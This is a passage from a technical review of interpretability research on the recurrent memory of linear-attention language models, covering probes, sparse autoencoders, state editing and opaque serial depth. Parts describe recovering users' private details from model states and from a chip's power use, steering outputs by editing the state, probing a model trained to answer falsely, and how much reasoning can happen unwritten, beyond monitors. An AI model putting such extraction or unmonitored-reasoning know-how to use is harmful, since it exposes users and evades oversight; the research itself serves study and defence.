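Because these conversations were closely matched, the result is good evidence that an instruction stored in the recurrent state affects the later response. Copying a whole state is usually weak evidence about any one item in it. However, a shift in scores is a smaller effect than a changed answer, and the instruction was in the text.

### Attributes that the text may not state

Age is a different kind of target because people can reveal it without mentioning it. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B the comments of 300 fictional authors from SynthPAI, a public dataset, without their profiles. A predictor trained on 8,192 raw state entries estimated the ages of new authors with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age of the training authors. Predictions of sex, relationship status and level of education also did better than always guessing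 the most common answer.

The authors' ages are the closest thing decoded in these experiments to information not stated in the text, but this result isn't good evidence that the model inferred them. Younger and older people write about different things in different words, so a state that keeps traces of the words also keeps clues to age. The predictor was trained on authors with known ages, so it could have learned from them that mentions of exams go with youth. A comparison with the median age can't show whether the model or the predictor made the connection.

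In the same study, Fu and colleagues recovered information from a Gated DeltaNet state without looking at its entries. They programmed a chip to read the state and recorded how much power it used. From these recordings, they identified the condition for 49 of 64 new people and the vault word for 42. When the chip processed public data instead, the figures were 18 and 15. On a GPU running a Granite model, they estimated age from power use with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age. These results show that the content of S affects the power used to read it, which matters more for security than for reasoning.

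An attribute can be decodable even from an untrained memory. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *LOCI*, built a model that generates video from a moving camera. Half of its 30 blocks have a Kimi Delta Attention memory, whose keys, values and queries depend on the camera's position and direction. They fitted a linear readout to the state to recover the camera's yaw, which is how far it has turned left or right since the first frame.

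On new camera paths, the readout had an R² of 0.946 and a median error of 3.6 degrees. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average.) An untrained memory with the same camera encoding gave about the same result, so Xia and colleagues attribute the success to the encoding and not to anything the model learned. In another pair of models, the one with the camera encoding had an R² 0.65 higher. Using only each state's singular values and overall size worked nearly as well as using the full matrix, with an R² of 0.941.

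The model received the camera's direction as an input with every frame, so the readout recovered information already in the input. Xia and colleagues also reset the recurrent state after every short chunk of video. In 15 of 16 test segments, this made the generated views less faithful when the camera returned to an earlier place. The model evidently uses the state, but a reset removes everything in it, so this test doesn't show that the model uses the camera's yaw in the form the readout found.

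### Learning a dictionary of writes

The classifiers and readouts above test for properties that a researcher has chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find recurring components without labels. It learns a large dictionary of entries and rebuilds each input as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its encoder determines which entries are active and their weights, and its decoder computes the sum. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and researchers can try to infer what an entry represents from the texts that activate it.

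Most sparse autoencoders for language models work on the vectors that pass between layers, but Young's WriteSAE works on recurrent states. It restricts each dictionary entry to an outer product, v_i w_iᵀ, where v_i corresponds to a value and w_i to a key. Each entry therefore has rank one, like a single write in Gated DeltaNet, so an experimenter can replace one of the model's writes with an entry. For a 128 × 128 state, an entry needs only 256 numbers. A standard sparse autoencoder could treat the same state as a list of 16,384 numbers, but each entry could then be any matrix and might blend dozens of writes.

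Young trained the autoencoder on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid, as it read 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each. The main results come from one head in layer 9. The dictionary for that head had 2,048 entries, up to 32 of which could be active at once, but only 316 were ever active on the held-out validation passages. Of these, 222 somewhat resembled the model's own writes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, and the other 94 had a similarity near zero. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two matrices that differ only in size, and close to 0 for unrelated ones.) A similarity of 0.26 is far above chance for matrices of this size, but it is still low, because an entry that similar to a write can account for only about 7 percent of the write's squared length, however it is scaled.

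Young describes three of the entries in detail. One is active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, another on fragments of proper names that the text has just introduced, and a third in the continuation of factual statements. All three are features of the text itself, and they represent categories rather than particular facts. For example, the entry for proper names marks that a name has appeared without identifying which name it is.

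### The replacement test

A dictionary can rebuild a state well even if its entries have no effect on the model, so Young tested whether the entries could replace the model's own writes. At a token where some entry was active, Young replaced the model's write to the state with the strongest active entry, scaled by its coefficient, and let the model continue. Young then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For comparison, Young also deleted the write without replacing it and, separately, replaced it with a random entry at the same coefficient.

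Across 4,851 positions tested in one head from each of three layers, the learned entry kept the output closer to the original than deletion did 92.4 percent of the time. The average was 89.3 percent across the 15 heads of layer 9 that had active entries. The table shows the median divergence in each layer.

| Layer | Learned entry | Deleted write | Random entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
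| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The learned entries were consistently better than no write, but they didn't reproduce the model's writes. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with a learned entry was still more than 70 percent of the median with no write. The test therefore recovers only part of a write's effect on the next token.

Two of Young's comparisons also make it doubtful that the entries capture individual writes. Replacing a write with an entry that barely resembled the model's writes beat deleting it 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 percent for entries that did resemble them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, whose reconstruction Young reduced to its strongest rank-one component, scored 91.36 percent at layer 9, compared with 91.25 percent for WriteSAE on the same positions. Young attributes the tie to the forget gate, which leaves the state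 dominated by a single direction that both methods find. If so, a replacement may work by restoring something common to many tokens rather than what the model wrote at a particular token.

The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. In one analysis, deleting a single write in this head changed the model's most likely next token at well over half the positions tested. In another, deleting the writes wherever one of the 222 write-like entries was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

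### Predicting the effect on a token

WriteSAE also comes with a formula for how a small addition to the state, ε v_i w_iᵀ, changes a later token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. Per unit of ε, the change in the logit of token T at a later time t is approximately

G (w_iᵀ q_t)(v_iᵀ e_T)

where G is the product of the forget gates since the addition, q_t is the query, and e_T is the vector that the model uses to score T as the next token. The addition first shrinks with each gate. The query then picks up what remains to the extent that it matches w_i. The result points along v_i, and it raises the score of tokens whose output vectors point the same way. The formula assumes that later writes don't erase the addition, and that the layers above pass v_i on without changing its direction.

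Young reports a median R² of 0.98 between the formula and the measured changes. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted G separately for every combination of prompt, entry and token to compensate for the effect of the upper layers. With so many fitted values, the high R² is weak evidence that the formula can predict an effect in advance. The formula also fit well only for the model's few most likely tokens, and by the fiftieth, R² had fallen to about 0.05.

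A fairer test is to use the formula to choose an edit and then measure the edit's effect. In 2,000 such trials, the target token's score moved in the predicted direction 84.6 percent of the time, but the formula predicted the size of the change poorly. Predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of 0.16, and R² was −0.06, slightly worse than predicting the average change every time.

### Where the dictionary fails

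The result of the replacement test doesn't hold reliably in other models, or even in a larger model in the same series. The table compares the heads that Young tested. Each trial compares a learned entry with deletion, so chance would give about 50 percent.

| Model | Median similarity of write-like entries | Entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.262 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.152 | 48% |
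| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 0.058 | 88.1% |

Resemblance to the model's writes doesn't predict success. DeltaNet has six entries that match its writes almost perfectly, but replacement there worked no better than chance. Without a forget gate, Young argues, the strongest direction in the state reflects the whole history and not the latest write. On Qwen3.5-4B, the autoencoder rebuilt the state more accurately than on the smaller model, so poor training isn't the explanation. An autoencoder can get better at describing S without getting better at finding the pieces the model put there. (An appendix claims replacement rates above 89 percent for Qwen models of all sizes, which the result on the 4B model contradicts.)

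When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, the number of write-like entries stayed roughly the same, but fewer than 1 percent of individual entries had a close match in another run. This fits the algebra of S, since many different sets of outer products can add up to the same matrix. A label such as "proper-name entry" therefore describes an entry in one trained dictionary and may not describe a fixed component of the model. The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its detailed results come from one head.

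GLA and Mamba-2 both write outer products to their states, as Gated DeltaNet does. Young is therefore mistaken to attribute the differences between architectures to the shape of their writes, and to class GLA and Mamba-2 as models that update a "diagonal" state. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) gives Mamba-2's write as a column vector times a row vector, with a single number for the decay. The diagonal matrix in GLA holds the forget gates, which act on the old state, not the write.

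A lack of rank-one writes therefore can't explain the low similarity in Mamba-2. The write rule also doesn't explain the differences within the Qwen3.5 series, where the similarity falls from 0.262 in the smallest model to 0.085 in the 27-billion-parameter one. If Young's dictionary entries for Mamba-2 were diagonal, as the paper describes them, they had the wrong shape for the model's writes and still beat deletion 88.1 percent of the time. This is another reason to doubt that a replacement succeeds by matching the write.

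### Changing the output by editing the state

Before Young's paper, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose had steered Mamba and RWKV-5 by changing their states, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They averaged a model's states over examples of some behaviour, subtracted the average over examples of the opposite behaviour, and added a multiple of the difference to the state in a new conversation. Young nevertheless describes the edits in the later paper as the first, to the author's knowledge, to steer a model through this kind of recurrent memory.

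In one demonstration, researchers computed the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to RWKV-5's state just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. Using the difference between the states for instructions to write about hate and about love produced a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the method works. Changing the state also affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. Also changing the vectors passed between layers added little, perhaps because those changes already alter the state.

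Paulo and colleagues showed that broad properties such as language and tone can be controlled through the state. Those properties came from the instructions used to build the difference, not from the text the model was answering, and the method doesn't read out any stored pair. In the same paper, they trained linear probes to recover correct answers from a Mamba model that had learned to give false ones. Those probes used the vectors between layers, so their results are not evidence about what the recurrent state holds.

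Young edited the state to make the model produce specific words. For each target token, Young used the logit formula to choose a direction that should raise the token's score, then wrote it into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. The model then generated 20 tokens. For targets that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 33.3 to 100 percent. Less likely targets never appeared, with or without the edit. Across all four groups of targets, the share rose from 8.3 to 25.0 percent. Each group had 300 trials, but all of them used the same 30 prompts, so the 100 percent result is weaker evidence than it would be with 300 different prompts. Doubling the size of the edit made it less effective, and the same method had no effect on Mamba-2.

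These edits show that a large enough write to S can put a chosen word into the output. They aren't evidence about what the dictionary recovered, because Young computed their directions from the model's output weights, not from the learned entries. Two other experiments used the learned entries. In one, removing an entry's contribution lowered the log-probability of the token it most favoured by a median of 0.116 nats, but that token ranked around 68,000th before the removal, so the change would not be visible in the text.

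In the other experiment, on Qwen3.5-4B, Young amplified the layer 9 entries that were most active at sentence boundaries. Line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens when the entries were at five times their usual strength, and to 13.4 at ten times. Amplifying random entries to ten times their usual strength raised the number to 19.0. Young then tried to change the number of capitalised words by amplifying layer 12 entries associated with proper nouns, and found no effect. No entry in that dictionary clearly separated proper nouns from other words.

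## What does a successful linear probe on the state prove?

A linear probe that works on new texts proves that a property is decodable from S. Controls can narrow down where the probe's score comes from, but a researcher has to change S to find out whether the model uses the property.

### Fitting a probe to a matrix

A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the probe's inputs and picks the answer with the highest score. The simplest way to apply one to S is to flatten the matrix into a list of entries. A 128 × 128 head then provides 16,384 inputs, and the probe needs one weight per input for each possible answer. Yarden and colleagues flattened the states of their Mamba-2 models to recover one of 20 professions. Each layer has 128 heads with a 64 × 128 state, so a probe on a whole layer would have about a million inputs and 21 million weights.

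Researchers can first reduce the list by keeping only the directions along which the states vary most, averaging over the rows or columns, or using a summary such as the singular values. Any of these may discard the property they are looking for.

A bilinear probe keeps the matrix S intact. Each answer has two vectors, u with d_v entries and w with d_k entries, and its score is uᵀSw. For a 128 × 128 head, that is 256 weights per answer. Multiplying S by w reads the state with w as the query, and the dot product with u measures how well the result matches a particular value. In the additive two-pair memory, w = (1, −0.75) and u = (1, 0) give a score of 3, the first number of v1.

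A bilinear probe's score is still linear in S, because it is a flattened probe whose weights form a rank-one matrix, uwᵀ, like a single write to the state. This probe suits a model that always stores the property under the same address. If the address changes from text to text, the researcher can use the model's query as w and fit only u, which leaves 128 weights per answer.

### More inputs than examples

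Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 texts "France" or "India" and flattens one head's state for each. Fitting the probe means finding 16,384 weights that satisfy 1,000 equations, one per text. If the flattened states are in general position, which here means that none is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are, so the probe would perfectly fit even labels chosen by coin toss. This is guaranteed only up to 16,384 texts, but with twice as many, a linear probe can still fit half of all possible ways of dividing them into two groups.

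Therefore, only accuracy on new texts is evidence about what S stores, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels could not predict the labels of new texts better than chance. The classifiers in the attack on Qwen3.5-2B described earlier had 8,192 inputs and only 384 training conversations, so they could probably have fitted any labels. Their results are still informative because they were tested on conversations from other people.

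Even with a proper test set, a large probe's weights are a poor guide to where the model stores the property, because many different sets of weights fit the training texts equally well. Searching through many heads also produces some high scores by luck. If a researcher tested a separate probe on each of Qwen3.8-27B's 2,304 recurrent heads, using 128 texts with four possible answers, the best one would score nearly 40 percent by luck, assuming independent errors, compared with an average of 25 percent for guessing. The researcher should choose the head on one set of texts and measure its accuracy on another.

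A bilinear probe has much less capacity to memorise, but it still has some. Even with u fixed, the 128 weights in w can fit any two-way labelling of 128 texts in general position.

### What each control rules out

Random labels test for memorisation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a version in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For the Eiffel Tower question, the researcher would assign every monument a random country. A probe that predicts the random countries as well as the real ones may only have learned to recognise the monuments.

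Probes with similar accuracy can differ in selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate as probes on a random representation but much more selective. Linear probes were also more selective than small neural-network probes of similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure because the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the probes' control-task accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and a state that preserves word identities well can lower a probe's selectivity.

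High selectivity doesn't prove that the representation encodes the property either, although it indicates this according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). For example, a probe could predict India from mentions of rupees. The random labels contain no such regularity, so this shortcut would raise selectivity.

Shuffled labels can rule out a shortcut based on position. S changes as a text gets longer, so a probe may detect a state's position and predict the most common label there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested for this shortcut in transformers using control probes. It shuffled their labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes did better than these controls.

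Probing an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the architecture and the input encoding. Even with random weights, S contains traces of the words, because the update still adds up outer products computed from those words. In the video model described earlier, the camera direction was as easy to decode from an untrained memory as from a trained one.

Probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them, show how much the words alone reveal. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a transformer with 2.3 million parameters that runs its layers in a loop, on a task whose input contained a leak the model could exploit for reward. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 (perfect separation, where guessing gives 0.5) at every depth of the loop, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning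 and probes on the input embeddings alone. Knowing only whether the leak was present gave an AUROC of 0.99.

Fatima concludes that the loop added nothing for monitoring this exploit, and that any study of this kind needs an input baseline. The model in that study has no matrix memory, but an input baseline is at least as important for S, because S exists to keep information about the input.

The remaining baseline uses which words occurred but not how the text combined them. In an informal experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small transformer, processed about 4,000 simulated login sessions. A linear probe on its activations predicted which of six conditions each session was in, such as "logged in" or "locked". The transcripts never stated the condition. The probe was right 88.6 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common condition was right 20 percent of the time, but a classifier that used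 only the words of the transcript reached 76.9 percent.

The probe's score was more informative on cases where the same events lead to different conditions depending on their order. No method that ignores order could score above 60.4 percent on these cases, and the probe scored 80.8 percent. This is good evidence that the activations reflected the order of events, which the overall score couldn't have established.

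Yarden and colleagues' profession test has a similar safeguard. With 20 professions and the 150 entries they normally used for the NVIDIA model, nearly every profession appears in every list, so knowing that a profession is in the list does little to identify the target's. Probe size also can't explain why the probe did better with the "target" flag, since they used the same kind of probe without the flag. They still treat probe accuracy as a correlation and base their causal claims on their gate transplants.

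### Deleting what the probe found

A probe that passes all these controls may still have found something the model doesn't use. Researchers commonly check this by deleting the probe's direction from the model's activations and measuring how much worse the model performs. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can be badly misleading. Its experiments used the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer, rather than S, but the same problem applies to S.

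One task was parity, in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each point whether the number of ones so far is odd. A linear probe read the answer from a fine-tuned 130-million-parameter Mamba with about 98 percent accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02 percent. But replacing one token's whole vector at the second-to-last layer with the vector from another run closed 97.5 percent of the gap between the two runs' scores for the other run's answer. The same replacement closed 98.4 percent of the gap on a bracket-counting task.

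In a small Mamba trained on parity, the deletion removed almost none of the information the probe had found, so we cannot conclude from it that the information does not matter. Jiang fitted a new probe after the deletion, and it scored 98.8 percent, compared with 98.7 before. Jiang explains this with a vector that contains the same value twice, (y, y). If the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and both a new probe and the model can still use the second.

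Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted the directions it used, removing up to 256 of the 768 directions. The 130-million-parameter Mamba lost 89 percent of its above-chance accuracy on parity, compared with 1.3 percent when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. Some of the information remained, since a new probe still scored 63.5 percent where guessing would score 50, and results varied considerably between training runs. Even so, the loss shows that the model did need the information the probe had read, contrary to the first impression.

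The result is less informative about intermediate steps. Parity is the answer the model has to give, and Jiang erased it in one of the last two layers, where removing it comes close to removing the output. The transplant has the same limitation, because only one layer came after it.

An intervention can also wrongly suggest that a model normally relies on a set of directions. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing such directions altered the output through a pathway that was otherwise dormant.

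In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether information can be decoded from recurrent states and whether the model uses it. Their method, a Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to the state affect the model's final vectors, averages this over 1,000 ordinary texts, and uses the result to translate states into words. It needs no labels, so it can't overfit to them. As a control, they scrambled the order of the state's entries. On multi-step questions in Mamba-2, combining the states with the residual stream recovered intermediate concepts better than the residual stream alone, while combining scrambled states with it recovered them worse.

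Changing the concepts was much less successful. When Wang and Reid replaced one intermediate concept with another in both the state and the residual stream, three Mamba models gave the answer that followed from the new concept in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials, and a hybrid did so in 15. The models' weakness may explain part of the failure, since they answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly. Another kind of edit often made the model output the new concept itself, which shows only that the edit reached the output. For example, if Newton replaces Einstein in a question about a scientist's first name, the model should answer "Isaac", not "Newton".

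### When the probe fails but the content is there

The model reads S more flexibly than a linear probe does. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes the output of a DeltaNet layer as a function of the read S_t q_t that typically includes a nonlinear feedforward network. The query q_t also changes with the current token. A linear probe has fixed weights and no nonlinearity, so it can miss content whose address changes from text to text.

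*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) may provide an example. Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 columns of the final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and trained a small neural network on the average to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The network labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that weren't. Classifiers trained on the layers' outputs did better than chance. Wagh and Singh suggest that the model's own readout of the state preserves information that isn't linearly accessible in the raw matrix.

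The experiment can't establish that, because averaging over the columns is a read with a fixed query whose entries are all 1/16, and there is no reason to expect the model to store anything useful where that query reads. The averaged states also pointed in almost the same direction, and the classifier normalised each one separately, which doesn't remove the large component they share. The same kind of averaged state did contain some information about the text, since it gave 79 percent accuracy on whether a film review was positive, where guessing would score about 50.

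A probe can also miss information that is present. When Jiang made the penalty on large weights much too strong, one probe's accuracy fell from 97.8 to 41.8 percent on the same activations. In one of the small Mamba models, Jiang erased directions until a new linear probe scored 51.4 percent on parity, practically chance, but the model still solved the task. Only a normalisation step and the output layer came after the erasure, so the answer must have survived in a form that the linear probes missed.

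Researchers can at least check whether a probe's errors are random. In the login experiment, the probe could not distinguish two failed attempts from a locked account. Two new probes, trained on separate halves of the data, agreed on only 34 percent of the cases that the original got wrong. If the model had kept a consistent but mistaken count, the new probes should have agreed much more often. Their disagreement suggests that the state held nothing stable that a linear probe could read, though a nonlinear probe might still have found something.

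### A test for two stated facts

A sound test of reasoning needs prompts in which neither the words nor any single fact reveals the answer. For example, a prompt could say, "Ana has the red key. Ben has the blue key. The red key opens the attic. The blue key opens the cellar," and then ask which room Ana can open. Swapping the keys, the rooms or both gives three more prompts with the same words.

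| Ana's key | Red key opens | Blue key opens | Ana can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Attic | Cellar | Attic |
| Red | Cellar | Attic | Cellar |
| Blue | Attic | Cellar | Cellar |
| Blue | Cellar | Attic | Attic |

Knowing only which words appear, only which key Ana has, or only which key opens which room gives a 50 percent chance of guessing the answer here. The researcher should also vary the order of the sentences so that position doesn't help predict the answer.

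Recovering "red" for Ana from S would show only that the model stored a stated pair. The interesting target is the pair "Ana, attic", which the text never states. A linear probe is well suited to finding it because the probe can't easily combine the two stated facts behind it. In the lowest layer, each write depends only on nearby words, so an additive state is the sum of one part that depends on who has which key and another that depends on which key opens which room. The probe's score is then also a sum of two such parts.

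For any such probe, the scores for the first and last rows of the table must add up to the same total as the scores for the middle two. But to get all four right, the probe would have to score the first and last rows above some threshold and the middle two below it, which would make the totals different. It can therefore get at most three of the four right, or 75 percent. A score well above that in a higher layer would be evidence that the model had combined the facts. (The delta rule and token-dependent gates can mix the two parts without any reasoning, so the researcher should also measure the score on an untrained copy and on the lowest layer.)

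The test set should use people and keys that the probe didn't see in training, so that memorised names don't help. A fixed address won't help either, because a vector w that matches Ana's address may not match Dev's. Instead, the researcher can run the model on "Which room can Dev open?" without the facts, record the query it computes, and use that query to read S. The rooms must be the same as in training, because the probe has no weights for a room it wasn't trained on.

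The prompt should also put the question before the facts. Otherwise the model may not combine the facts until it answers, and a copy of S taken before then would not contain the reasoning step.

Transplanting the whole state would carry the stated facts along with the derived pair, so the researcher should change the derived pair alone:

S′ = S + (c_cellar − c_attic) aᵀ

Here c_cellar and c_attic are the vectors representing the two rooms in that head, and a is Ana's address, scaled so that a read with her query returns the full change. The model then answers questions about Ana's room, her key and the room that the red key opens. If it answers "cellar" for her room but still gives the original answers to the other two, it used the stored conclusion. If it still answers "attic", it may have worked out the answer again from the two facts, or used a copy in another head. The researcher should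 therefore make the edit in every head where the probe succeeds, try it in both directions, and compare it with random edits of the same size.

### When the text never mentions the link

The harder version leaves B out of the text. For example, a prompt might say "Lina photographed the Taj Mahal. Omar photographed the Colosseum. Each then flew to the capital of the country in the picture. Lina landed in". The link for Lina is India, and the matched prompt swaps the two monuments. Both monuments appear in both prompts, so a probe for Lina's country has to distinguish which one she photographed.

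Training the probe on some monuments and testing it on others stops it from memorising which monument is where. It may still succeed because the name "Taj Mahal" suggests India, so it has to outperform a probe trained on the input embeddings with the same split. Even then, India might be in S only because the model associates it with the monument. Wang and Reid's main example has this weakness. Their question is which country lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle, and they recovered "Seattle" from the state of Mamba-2. The intermediate step needed to answer the question is Washington, and Seattle may be in the state only because the model associates that city with the Space Needle.

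One way to separate association from reasoning is to change the question about the monument. If the prompt states at the start that the question will be about the river beside each monument, the model doesn't need the country to answer. If India is still just as easy to decode from S, it is probably there by association. The model is more likely to be deriving the country as a step if India is much easier to decode when the question is about the country.

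The final edit replaces India with Italy at Lina's address and leaves the Taj Mahal in place. It is worth trying only on models that can name both capitals. If the model uses the stored country, it should give Rome as the city where Lina landed and still give the Taj Mahal as what she photographed. An answer of "Italy" would show only that the edit had put that word into the output. If the model still outputs "New Delhi", it may have derived the country again from the Taj Mahal, or it may never have needed the copy in S.

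## Can the recurrent state carry a chain of reasoning steps forward?

A recurrent state can carry an intermediate result to any later token, but only the layer that wrote the result can read it, and only the layers above can build on what that layer reads. If the model doesn't output the intermediate results as text, each lookup in a chain must therefore happen in a higher layer than the one before, so the number of layers limits the chain's length. But a single layer can use its own recurrence to track something that changes, such as who holds which key after a series of swaps, if its update rule allows it.

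### Where an intermediate result can travel

At each token, a layer receives a vector from the layer below, updates its own state, reads from that state and passes the result up. Information can therefore move to a higher layer at the same token or to the same layer at a later token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls these directions "up" and "right". Information can return to a lower layer only through a written token, which the model chooses from the output of its last layer and feeds into its first.

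Suppose a model with 24 recurrent layers has read "Ana has the red key. The red key opens the attic," and must now answer which room Ana can open. It needs two lookups, from Ana to red and from red to attic. If layer 9 makes the first lookup, layer 15 can use the result, "red", to make the second. But if the model works out "red" only at layer 15, and only layer 9's state holds the pair "red, attic", it can't make the second lookup. Waiting for more tokens doesn't help, because layer 9 gets its input from layers 1 to 8, and nothing from layer 15 reaches them.

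If the model outputs "red" as a token, the word enters at layer 1, and layer 9 can look it up. The model could also avoid the problem by storing a second copy of "red, attic" in a layer above 15. Every recurrent layer can write to its state at every token, so such copies may well exist, but a copy is useful only if the layer stored it under an address that the later query will match.

The same argument applies to longer chains. A layer computes its keys, queries, values and gates from its input, so it can't use what it reads from S as a key or query in that same layer. Each lookup that depends on the previous one needs a higher layer. Without generating text, a 24-layer model can make at most 24 dependent lookups in its states, whether it reads ten tokens or a million. Recalling facts from its weights, such as the capital of India, also uses up layers.

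This limit remains even when the question comes before the facts, as in the two-fact test described earlier. The model can then look up who holds the red key as it reads the second sentence, and a higher layer can store "attic" under Ana. But any further lookup that starts from "attic" has to happen in a layer above that one.

### How much unwritten computation a recurrence adds

Ordinary transformers have the same restriction, so the layer order alone doesn't distinguish them from recurrent models. But recurrent layers also pass their states through a long series of updates. This could let them do much more computation without writing it out, depending on whether the update is linear.

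A classical recurrent network updates its state with a formula such as h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t), where x_t is the input and tanh is a function that squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Because of the squashing, there is no general shortcut for working out the effect of a thousand updates without performing them in order. The Gated DeltaNet update, by contrast, has the form

S_t = S_{t-1} A_t + B_t,  A_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ),  B_t = β_t v_t k_tᵀ

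and neither A_t nor B_t depends on the state. Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

S_{t+1} = S_{t-1} (A_t A_{t+1}) + (B_t A_{t+1} + B_{t+1})

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens and 20 for a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, opaque serial depth, takes such shortcuts into account. It is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between points a person can read, such as written tokens. Each operation takes at most two numbers, but a circuit can add numbers in pairs, so adding up n numbers counts as a chain of about log₂ n operations. If several circuits compute the same function, the measure uses the shallowest one of reasonable size, even if the software performs the operations one after another.

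For L layers, T tokens and vectors of length D, the depth grows as follows.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Classical recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds its last hidden vector back as input for T_c unwritten steps | L T_c (log T + log D) |

For Gemma 3 27B, a Google transformer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T sequential operations over T tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds 20. A classical recurrent layer adds at least one sequential operation per token, or at least 100,000 over 100,000 tokens.

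Gated linear-attention models are much closer to transformers in unwritten depth. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that Mamba adds overhead that grows with the logarithm of the text length. For DeltaNet layers, the overhead grows with a power of that logarithm because each merging round multiplies full matrices. They call the resulting increase for Kimi K3 moderate. A looped model, which runs its layers several times per token, can avoid the layer-order limit if layers at different depths share an attention cache. Its unwritten depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

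These figures are bounds on what a design could compute, and they depend on how depth is defined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Gemma 3 1B a depth of 4,490. In an earlier version of Sheffield and colleagues' work, Redwood Research gives it 1,954, using more powerful basic operations. High depth also doesn't necessarily mean much reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no DeltaNet layers, but about 12,200 of its depth comes from a routine that repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers. Redwood Research calls that a flaw in the measure. It considers Kimi K3's extra depth a real but smaller concern, and probably less of one than the same depth from stacked layers. That view fits the algebra, because the extra depth consists of multiplying transition matrices, which can't turn a retrieved value into a new address.

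### Tracking a state that changes

Multiplying transition matrices can still do useful work. Suppose S stores Ana's key at the address (1, 0) and Ben's at (0, 1), so the first column of S represents "red" and the second "blue". The text then says that they swap keys. Take α = 1, β = 2, v = (0, 0) and k = (1, −1)/√2. The transition matrix becomes

I − 2kkᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

which exchanges the two columns. A read at Ana's address now returns "blue", although the text never says that Ana has the blue key. Another swap restores the original arrangement. The recurrence has performed an inference inside S without using another layer.

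This works only because β is 2, whereas the standard layer keeps β between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and the same key, both columns become the average of red and blue, and the memory no longer distinguishes the two people. A standard layer can't write the correct new values instead, because it computes v without access to its own state. The model would need one layer to look up who holds what and a higher layer to store the new arrangement.

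Parity, the odd-or-even task described earlier, is the simplest example of the same limit. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction, and a negative eigenvalue reverses them. When the key has length one, the Gated DeltaNet transition matrix has eigenvalue α(1 − β) along the key and α in every perpendicular direction. If α and β both lie between 0 and 1, so do all the eigenvalues.

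In a text consisting only of ones, the first layer applies the same update at each token. Along one direction of the state, the update is s_t = λ s_{t-1} + b, where λ is the eigenvalue. The answer has to alternate forever, but the state can't do this when λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at zero goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 towards 2, until rounding makes successive values identical. With λ = 1 it goes 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a usable count until it exceeds what a fixed-precision number can represent. With λ = −1 and b = 0, a state that starts at 1 alternates between −1 and 1, as the task requires.

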